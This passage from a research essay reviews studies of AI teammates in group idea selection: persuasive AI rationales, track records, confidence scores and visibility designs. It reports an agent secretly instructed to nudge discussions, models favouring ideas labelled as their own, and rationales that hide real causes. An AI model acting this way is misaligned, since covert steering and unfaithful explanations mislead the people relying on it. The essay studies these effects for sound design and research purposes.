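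This gap probably comes from very few projects. Across all 28 rejections, people overrode the AI about 40 percent of the time without a rationale and 35 percent with one. If rationales affected only the wrong rejections, a 40-point gap on those would average out to 5 points overall if about one rejection in eight was wrong, which is three or four projects. If rationales also made people follow the correct rejections more often, the number of wrong rejections would be even smaller. About 21 people judged each project in each condition, so the result may depend heavily on how well GPT-4 happened to argue against those few projects.

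### Expert agreement as a standard

A panel of experts is a reasonable standard for a project that nobody has tried yet, but its ratings are still opinions, and averaging them removes only some of the error. If each expert's rating is off by about one point at random, the average of four will be off by about half a point. But if all four rate unfamiliar projects one point too low, the average will also be one point too low, and adding more experts with the same bias won't correct it.

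Experts may well share such a bias. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe a bias against original ideas, which evaluators find uncertain and compare with familiar examples. They also warn that panels develop their own unspoken criteria for what looks promising, and that an AI trained on a panel's past decisions will copy those criteria. In the experiment, GPT-4 worked from examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. If the four experts judged as earlier panels did, an evaluator who followed the AI in rejecting an unusual project would have counted as correct. The experiment could therefore have missed some wrong rejections, although the experts did disagree with the AI about some projects.

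Studies of creativity often treat agreement between judges as a sign of reliability. For example, Addis et al. (2026) examined whether repeated AI ratings are as reliable as those of expert judges. But judges can agree and still miss important differences in quality. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), four human experts and ten language models rated the same product proposals. The models' ratings were consistent with one another but missed a difference in quality between two sets of teams that the human experts detected.

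De Freitas and colleagues suggest training screening models on what happened after launch instead of on panels' decisions. That would provide a better standard for ideas that went ahead, but it cannot help much with rejected ideas, because they were never launched. To find out how good those were, an organisation would have to carry out a random sample of them, which is practical for a remote host rota but not for a medical device.

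### What a wrong rejection costs

The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. At MIT Solve, a weak project that passes the first screen mainly takes up other people's time, because it still has to convince outside judges and then a panel that hears finalists pitch. If a strong project fails the first screen, there is no later stage where someone could notice the mistake.

Suppose that experts would advance 40 of 100 ideas. With bare recommendations, evaluators wrongly pass 18 ideas and wrongly reject 8, for a total of 26 mistakes. With rationales, they wrongly pass 11 and wrongly reject 13, for a total of 24. Rationales therefore prevent 7 wrong passes but add 5 wrong rejections, which makes them the worse choice if a wrong rejection is more than 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong pass. These numbers are invented, but Okoone's account of the 2026 version describes the same pattern,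 with fewer wrong passes and substantially more wrong rejections.

In innovation, *c* is probably well above 1.4. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people generate ideas to find the very best ones, and that one exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones. Okoone cites Xerox's decisions to end early work on Ethernet and PostScript as examples of what a company can lose by rejecting an idea. People know about these cases because the technologies succeeded elsewhere. Most wrongly rejected ideas leave no such record, so a group will tend to underestimate how many it has lost.

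In other tasks, accepting a bad idea is worse than rejecting a good one. A group screening ideas for legal problems, for example, may prefer to reject too many, so an AI that argues persuasively for rejection could be useful.

### From individual judges to groups

Participants judged alone in both the MIT Solve experiment and the hiring experiment where Gemini's reasons made people rely less on their private knowledge. Discussion might correct some of their mistakes. In MIT Solve's normal process, two people screen each project independently and meet if they disagree.

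Ayoubi's figures give a rough idea of how much a second evaluator could help. If one evaluator follows the AI's wrong rejection 20 percent of the time when it gives no rationale, two independent evaluators will both follow it 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). The other 96 percent of the time, at least one will object and the project will be reconsidered. With a rationale, each evaluator follows the wrong rejection 60 percent of the time, so both follow it 36 percent of the time and the project is reconsidered only 64 percent of the time. Two people who read the same persuasive rationale may also make the same mistake for the same reason, which would lower the 64 percent further.

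What happens at the meeting is harder to predict. The person who wants to keep the project has to argue against both a colleague and a finished text that the colleague can quote, but the text also gives the two of them specific claims to check together.

Huang and colleagues studied groups that worked together, but they varied when teams could use an AI, not whether it gave reasons. They assigned 444 people to 148 teams of three for a 40-minute product-design task, with 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best, and 10 to review. Some teams could use a language model only during the search, some only during selection, and some throughout. Others had no AI, or had it during the search with a warning not to rely on it too much.

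The experts rated the work of teams that had the AI during the search 0.36 points (0.62 standard deviations) higher than the work of teams that had it during selection, and 0.49 points higher than the work of teams without AI. Teams that had the AI during selection did not do detectably better than teams without it, even though the two sets of teams with 15 minutes of access sent the AI about the same number of requests.

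A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why timing could matter. The early teams had about 20 distinct ideas when selection began, and the late teams had about 4. Suppose the quality of ideas is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a team can identify its best three. The best three of 4 ideas will average 60, and the best three of 20 will average about 90. If the team then adds late ideas without comparing them with the others, the average becomes:

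average quality = (kept ideas × their average + late ideas × 50) / (kept ideas + late ideas)

If three kept ideas average 60 and two late ones average 50, the five together average (180 + 100) / 5, or 56. The gain from a large pool also depends on the team's judgement. A team that picked three ideas at random would average 50 whether it had 4 ideas or 20, so a rationale that interferes with judgement would lower the team's average most when it has many ideas.

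The late teams seemed to use the AI to look for more options. They used 29 percent of their requests during selection to seek new options, compared with 11 percent for teams that had the AI from the start. They submitted 73 percent more proposals than teams without AI, but the quality was not detectably better. Some of the AI's text went into the submission almost word for word without appearing in the team's chat, because the AI replied only to the member who had asked. The other two members then had no chance to judge the idea or any reasons given for it.

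The task may have encouraged this behaviour, since the researchers told teams that scoring would take quantity into account. A group that must end up with exactly three ideas has less reason to keep adding more. In a shared chat, like the one in the invented session, everyone would also see the AI's late suggestions.

A much larger field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate*, randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop products with or without AI, either alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. This suggests that an AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes to product development, but the experiment covers the whole task, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from selecting ideas.

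An AI that argues against the group's favourite may help groups more than one that defends its own recommendation. The AI facilitator in the experiment by Córdova and colleagues helped groups pick the right job candidate. It could play devil's advocate, but it could also intervene in other ways, so dissent alone may not explain the improvement. The contrarian AI tested by Yan and colleagues had some benefit in the survival task but reduced psychological safety. Both tasks had a right answer, and neither AI was defending its own idea.

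### Whether to withhold the reasons

De Freitas and colleagues propose that organisations withhold AI rationales during screening, because people check less for themselves when a recommendation comes with reasons. The MIT Solve results support this fairly directly, since rationales made people follow the AI more without improving their decisions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) similarly reports that when doctors and laypeople judged medical images in an experiment, adding explanations to an AI's recommendation did more harm than good in some situations.

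De Freitas and colleagues suggest having an AI write the strongest case for an idea before people score it, which could protect unusual ideas from quick rejection. But they also warn that fluent writing raises scores regardless of the idea's quality, so a group would need a case of similar length and style for every idea, or it would favour the ones the AI had written about best.

Hiding the reasons also does not make people independent of the AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had made the mistake. Such a grade resembles a wrong rejection, and the teachers' reluctance came from what they believed about its source. In the MIT Solve experiment, too, the recommendation alone changed far more decisions than the rationale did.

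The main objection to withholding reasons is that people cannot contest a choice without knowing the reasons for it. If the AI rejects the remote host plan and explains that "it needs new software", the designer can reply that the group's current software is enough, but if it only writes "reject", she has to guess what to defend. *Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"*, a paper about decisions in the justice system, argues for systems whose logic people can see and challenge by default. It adds that transparency is useless if the person overseeing the system cannot act on it.

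Explanations can also expose a bias that a bare recommendation would hide, and in some settings they can improve decisions. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would fail to repay. When explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, people were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned more profit. In another experiment, people undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate by complementing what they already knew.

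However, Chan also found that people avoided the explanations when their bonuses depended on repayment, apparently because they preferred not to know. Making reasons available on request may not be enough if the people choosing have an interest in the result. The engineer has little incentive to ask why the AI rejected the designer's plan if the rejection makes his own more likely to be chosen.

The two sides also mean somewhat different things by "explanation". Chan's explanations revealed what the AI's predictions depended on. A paragraph from a language model may leave out the real cause of its choice, as the experiments with planted cues found, so publishing it may not expose a bias. Lane and colleagues likewise describe GPT-4's rationales as plausible narratives that fit its output rather than insights into how it works. The designer can still use such a paragraph to correct a false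 claim about her plan, but the AI may keep rejecting the plan for a reason it never gave.

In the "black box" condition of the MIT Solve experiment, people saw no rationales but could still see which of the five criteria a project had failed. A group could likewise have its AI label a rejected idea "too expensive" or "does not help remote staff" without writing a paragraph. This would give the designer a specific reason to contest and leave the AI less room to persuade. It would work less well for a verdict such as "not good enough", because a short label like that explains almost nothing. Such verdicts were among the cases in which the rationales had most influence.

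People who look further into a recommendation may also use the reasons better. In the 2024 analysis of mouse clicks, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override the AI when it rejected a project on a factual criterion, particularly if they could see the AI's rationale. They may have found errors by checking, or they may have already doubted the verdict and looked for evidence against it.

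According to Okoone, the researchers suggest testing systems that give reasons for both accepting and rejecting an idea, disclose uncertainty or invite disagreement. In the experiment on exam problems, arguments for and against an answer helped people most, though only slightly. A group could also have each member choose three ideas privately before seeing the AI's three, then read its reasons only for ideas on which the choices differ. This would record the members' own judgements before a persuasive explanation could change them, and the designer could still find out why the AI had left out her plan.

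## What can make an AI credible and readable besides explanations

People can sometimes sensibly believe an AI that has not explained its choices. If most of the ideas on its earlier shortlists had worked, the group would have good reason to take the next one seriously. Reasons matter most when somebody needs to dispute a choice, as the designer does when the AI leaves out her plan, or when the reasons include a claim that a teammate can check. Otherwise, people can judge the AI by its results and by what they see it do.

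### Track record and feedback on results

In a live trivia tournament, experienced players judged their AI teammates largely by results. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 players in nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16. Entrants in an open competition had built the agents on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and players knew the agents only by nicknames. On some questions, any person or agent could buzz in and answer for the team, and a hasty wrong answer lost the team points. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, so a team that left one on was trusting it to answer unsupervised.

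An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on. But 73 percent of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, when the agent might already have lost the team points. After a few rounds of visible results, teams also came to pick agents roughly in order of performance, although nobody had told them which were good.

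Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared feedback on results with information about how a model works. They measured how far people moved towards the AI's prediction:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has given the advice a weight of 0.75. In two experiments, feedback on results raised the weight people gave the advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Making the model interpretable had a modest effect that varied with the cases the researchers counted.

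Without feedback, people may not learn how reliable an AI is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback after each question were persuaded more by assistants with better records. Without feedback, an assistant's record no longer predicted how persuasive it was, and participants rated good and bad assistants much the same. The paper cites earlier experiments in which people did recognise good advisers without feedback, apparently by comparing the advice with what they already believed. That is risky when a group is choosing ideas, because the group would come to trust an AI that agreed with it.

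A group choosing ideas gets little feedback on an AI's picks, and gets it slowly. Suppose the group tries all three ideas on the AI's first shortlist and all three work. This would happen about half the time with an AI that picks well 80 percent of the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and about a fifth of the time with one that picks well 60 percent of the time (0.6³ = 0.22). Three successes are therefore only 2.4 times as likely with the better AI, and the group still doesn't know whether the eleven ideas it dropped would have worked. The group could build a record faster by having the AI choose from old lists of ideas whose results the group knows, provided the model has no access to those results. It would have to repeat this test whenever the software changed to another model.

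### Agreement and stated confidence

The tournament also had questions on which people and agents worked together. Each team first agreed on an answer by itself. It then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. One researcher watched recordings and noted what the teams relied on when they revised an answer. They relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8 percent of cases, their own knowledge in 35.0 percent, explanations in 4.4 percent, confidence scores in 2.2 percent and an agent's reputation in 2.0 percent.

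These figures probably understate the influence of reputation, which had already helped teams decide which agents to pick and mute. An explanation can also sway someone who never mentions it. Nobody varied the explanations or scores at random, so the figures describe what players appeared to go by rather than what caused their decisions.

Gor and colleagues report that revisions based on agreement between agents were always right. But they also report that when both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10 percent of the time. These results are hard to reconcile unless the coding missed some of those cases. Teams also failed to adopt one agent's correct answer 64.5 percent of the time when the other agent repeated the team's wrong answer. A group choosing ideas should be at least as careful about agreement, since language models can agree closely about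 product proposals and still miss differences that human experts notice.

The confidence scores helped little. Teams that relied on them were right 52.3 percent of the time, perhaps because each agent calculated its score in its own way. An AI can do better by basing its statements about its strengths and weaknesses on a count of past errors. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this with 272 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was a statistical classifier, not a language model, and was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

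| Shown to participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. A general statement that the AI was right 80 percent of the time didn't help people tell which predictions to reject, but a figure for the particular case did. But this helped only when the figure was a good guide. The researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with misleadingly high figures, and in those cases these two groups followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction.

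A language model that chooses ideas has no such count until somebody compiles one. The group might find that the AI correctly judged 9 of 12 past ideas that depended on software, but only 3 of 9 that depended on people changing their habits. The group would then have good reason to give less weight to its opinion of a rota for remote hosts, even if it sounded confident.

### Claims that teammates can check

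Some explanations help people judge an answer more than others. In the tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12 percent more often. Of the 57 explanation features that Gor and colleagues tested, only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both whether the AI was right and whether people chose its answer. People otherwise responded to surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations.

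*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding general explanations to advice raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People overrode only 37.7 percent of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 percent without them, which was not a significant difference.

People who check an AI's claims may also trust it less. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the system less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. Both links were fairly weak. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking rather than the reverse. A designer who judged such a system by its trust ratings might remove the evidence, even though it helped users who doubted the system to find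 mistakes.

Workshop participants in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* valued a feature that linked the risks on their board to real incidents. An AI could similarly support the remote host plan by linking to the rotation setting in the group's video software instead of writing a paragraph about fairness.

### Whether people ask more of an AI than of a person

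If the engineer writes "I just like this one", his teammates may well accept it. It is uncertain whether they would accept the same sentence from an AI, because the evidence is mostly indirect and mixed. In one earlier study, empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had written them but not when they thought a machine had, which suggests that people hold machines to a stricter standard. But teachers were less likely to correct an unfair grade when they thought it came from an AI, which suggests a more lenient one.

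*Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) mentions two other relevant results. People who drew pictures with an AI called DuetDraw wanted explanations only when they asked for them. In another study, people brainstormed with the same scripted partner, and their experiences did not differ by whether they were told it was an AI or a human. Neither study directly tested how much explanation people require before they accept a choice. Researchers could test this by showing people the same unexplained shortlist, telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI, and counting how many in each group click a button that asks for reasons.

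A group has good reasons to ask more of an AI than of a human teammate. The engineer's teammates know his record and can question him next week, and he will have to live with the plan if it fails. The same model may also be choosing ideas for thousands of other groups, so one hidden bias could affect them all. But people also leave out causes when they explain their choices, sometimes because they don't know them. Requiring only the AI to explain itself would give the group more explanations without making them faithful.

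A higher standard for an AI makes more sense if it applies to evidence instead of reasons. A group can have a language model judge the same idea afresh under another name as often as the group likes, but the engineer would remember the idea. A group can reasonably expect such tests of an AI that helps decide which ideas to keep, even if its teammates never ask it to justify a particular choice.

### Making the AI's actions visible

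Groups also learn about their members by watching what they do. Young-Ng and colleagues suggest supporting this with social translucence, a design approach based on visibility, awareness and accountability that Thomas Erickson and Wendy Kellogg set out in 2000. Erickson and Kellogg's example is a door that swings out into a hallway and hits people. With a glass panel in the door, the person opening it can see someone on the other side (visibility) and knows to open it slowly (awareness). They also know that the other person can see them, so they would be to blame if they opened it carelessly (accountability).

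For an AI teammate, visibility could mean marking the ideas it considered and rejected as well as those it picked. A program can record that the remote host plan was in the prompt and that the model ranked it fourth. But if the AI writes that it is "still weighing the remote host", that is only generated text, and the AI may not be weighing anything. A board should therefore show recorded actions separately from the AI's own account of them.

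Awareness covers how people and the AI take account of each other. Young-Ng and colleagues propose slowing the AI to a human pace and giving it the same actions people have. If the AI could merge or delete ideas on the board, its teammates could interpret its actions as well as its messages. A slower pace would help them keep up, but it could also mislead them, because people tend to interpret a colleague's pause as thought or hesitation. Software that delays a finished message should therefore not label the delay "thinking".

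Accountability requires a record of who proposed, changed and selected each idea. People behave differently when they know others can see such a record, but there is no reason to expect a language model to do so unless someone has trained or instructed it to. The record still helps hold people to account, so it should also show who wrote the AI's instructions, who changed its settings and who accepted its edits. If the engineer told the AI to prefer cheap ideas, the designer can then raise this with him. People should be able to see the names, but the model should not see them when it judges the ideas, since models tend to rate work more highly when it is labelled as theirs.

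### When the AI speaks

A group may also find an AI easier to work with if it can control when the AI contributes. Of the 18 IBM employees who brainstormed with Koala in Houde and colleagues' study, 13 preferred the version that replied only on request. Many found the other version intrusive and complained that it wrote too much, too quickly. One participant added that it had "picked one of its own ideas as a favorite". This comment is a rare record of someone noticing and disliking what looked like an AI claiming ownership of an idea, though it does not show why the participant thought the AI made that choice.

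Nine months later, 14 of the 18 tried a new version with a control panel. Koala still scored each possible message from 0 to 100 for its value to the conversation, but members could now set the score it needed to post at 50, 75 or 90. They could also limit it to answering requests, but no group did. On average, members rated the controls 4.46 out of 5 for usefulness. The researchers had also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3 and rewritten the prompt to make the AI less dominant, so the controls may not be the main reason people now accepted its interruptions.

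A visible threshold helps people interpret the AI's behaviour as well as limit it. If the group has set the threshold to 90, its members know that the AI may be silent only because no message scored high enough, so they have less reason to think it has lost interest in an idea. But the label has to be clear. One participant assumed that a "high" setting would make Koala contribute more, but it made Koala contribute less.

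*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* found that participants preferred an assistant that answered only on request. It also compared that assistant with no AI in ten workshops. Teams assessing a companion chatbot felt more in control with the assistant (2.9 out of 5, compared with 2.0 without it), but teams assessing a system for allocating kidneys did not. Participants liked the assistant best for organising ideas and supplying expert information. People who asked for help under time pressure could still accept it too easily, and one noted that the team had become "less critical of what the tool said".

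### Where the AI appears

The layout of the screen also affects how people treat an AI and whether they notice its influence. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 18 pairs of people who knew each other hold video discussions with Lisa, a voice agent running on GPT-4o. Each pair did three tasks, such as deciding which rooms a school on Mars needed most. Without telling the participants, the researchers had the agent nudge each discussion towards an assigned preference, such as cultural and creative spaces for the Mars school.

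Each task used a different layout. In one, the agent sat at a virtual table with the pair and could speak whenever there was a lull. In another, it stayed at the edge of the screen until someone invited it in. In the third, it was absent from the shared call, and each person could consult it in a private room.

When the agent was at the table, people challenged it openly, and one person's doubts often prompted their partner to question it too. But they were also polite to it, asking for its opinion during lulls and holding back from interrupting it, partly because their partner was watching. This gave the agent more chances to promote its preference. Pairs who could send it back to the edge of the screen rarely did.

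In the private rooms, the agent's influence went unnoticed because it took the form of encouragement. One participant proposed a Japanese tea ceremony for a school course, and the agent praised the idea and connected it to trade routes. Back in the shared call, the pair turned from cultural experiences to trade. People also reported only the parts of the agent's advice that suited them, and sometimes said it agreed with them when it may not have. Johnson and colleagues suggest leaving some trace of private conversations in the shared space, which would let a partner check such claims.

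Participants' ratings of how much the agent had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between layouts. The questionnaires did not test whether people could name the agent's hidden preference, so the experiment shows how people responded to the agent but not how well they read its intentions. The layouts differed in both the agent's prominence and how much control people had, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

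### A cue that an AI "wants" to own an idea

Young-Ng and colleagues ask how to design a cue that expresses an AI's desire for ownership. On a shared board, the cue could be a coloured border or a small raised hand beside an idea. It is informative only if it appears more often when the AI has that desire than when it doesn't.

The agent Lisa raised its hand when another call to GPT-4o judged its next contribution relevant. It also did so automatically if it had not spoken for two minutes, with no check on whether it had anything relevant to add. Participants saw a raised hand in both cases, and when the agent was at the edge of the screen, they often invited it in earlier than they had intended because they were curious. A cue of ownership that worked this way would draw attention to an idea without helping anyone predict how the AI was likely to behave.

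The cue could instead report a measured tendency. While the group talks, the software would have the model choose from the same list many times, with different author labels. If the AI picks the remote host plan 70 percent of the time whoever's name is on it, the board could show "steady support", and the group would have a reason to look at the plan's merits. If support instead falls to 40 percent when the designer's name replaces the AI's, the board could show "picks this more often when labelled as its own". That result is much closer to an ownership claim, and the group would have a reason to give the AI's support less weight.

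Such a cue needs many runs. With 20 runs for each label and support near 50 percent, the margin of error for the measured gap is about 31 percentage points either way. Reducing this to 10 points takes about 190 runs for each label. The result may also change as the conversation grows, so the software would have to repeat the test or show when the test last ran.

If someone has told the AI what to favour, it is simpler to say so. Lisa's partners would have learned more from a line on the screen that read "instructed to argue for cultural and creative spaces" than from any gesture.

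The main objection to showing that an AI wants its idea chosen is that this encourages anthropomorphism, or attributing human feelings and motives to things that may not have them. People in the video discussions already did this without any cue of ownership. One described treating the agent as a "third coworker", and another said that its humanlike manner made it harder to ignore. With such a cue on the board, some people might keep a weak idea to be polite, and others might resent the pretence. When Koala repeatedly praised the group's ideas, one participant found it "a little off-putting" and wanted Koala to sound more neutral.

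A designer can give people accurate information about the AI's tendencies without the word "wants". A neutral label such as "picks this more often when labelled as its own" conveys the same measurement and implies no feelings. A defender of the cue can argue that people will look for motives in the AI's enthusiastic messages anyway, and would have to guess without it. The defender can add that some people easily resist the social pressure, like the participant who said of Lisa, "I don't have to placate her". These arguments support giving people the information, but the stronger wording would be worth using only if it helped them predict the AI's choices better.

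### Testing the cue

Researchers could test this by adding the cue to the proposed experiment on whether people notice an AI's attachment, which uses AIs that favour their own ideas, follow the evidence or are enthusiastic about every idea. They would first use label swaps to confirm that each AI behaves as intended. Each group of three would then choose ideas with one of these AIs while seeing one of four boards. The first board would have no cue, and the second would show a raised hand at random. The third would show the AI's measured tendency in neutral words, and the fourth would word the same measurement as "wants this idea chosen".

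Before the final choice, each person would privately judge whether the AI's support for each of its ideas depended on having proposed it. The researchers could then calculate d′, the measure of how well people tell two cases apart. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Cue | Says support depends on authorship, when it does | Says so when it does not | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 0.25 |
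| Random raised hand | 70% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Measured tendency | 75% | 25% | 1.35 |

In this example, the random hand makes people see attachment more often but hardly improves their accuracy. Researchers who only asked people whether the AI seemed attached to its ideas would count the random hand as a success.

Comparing the two wordings would address the objection from anthropomorphism. If d′ is the same for both but groups keep more of the AI's weak ideas when the board shows "wants", the wording has added social pressure but no information. To identify weak ideas, the task would need a known answer or independent ratings. The researchers should also make the cue wrong in some cases, because people may stop reading the AI's messages once they can rely on a label, much as participants in the income experiment followed misleading confidence scores.

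Members of a group influence one another, so the experiment would need many groups for each combination of AI and cue. A smaller first version could show saved conversations to individuals. It would test whether they understand the cue, but not whether they would act on it when one of their own ideas was competing with the AI's.
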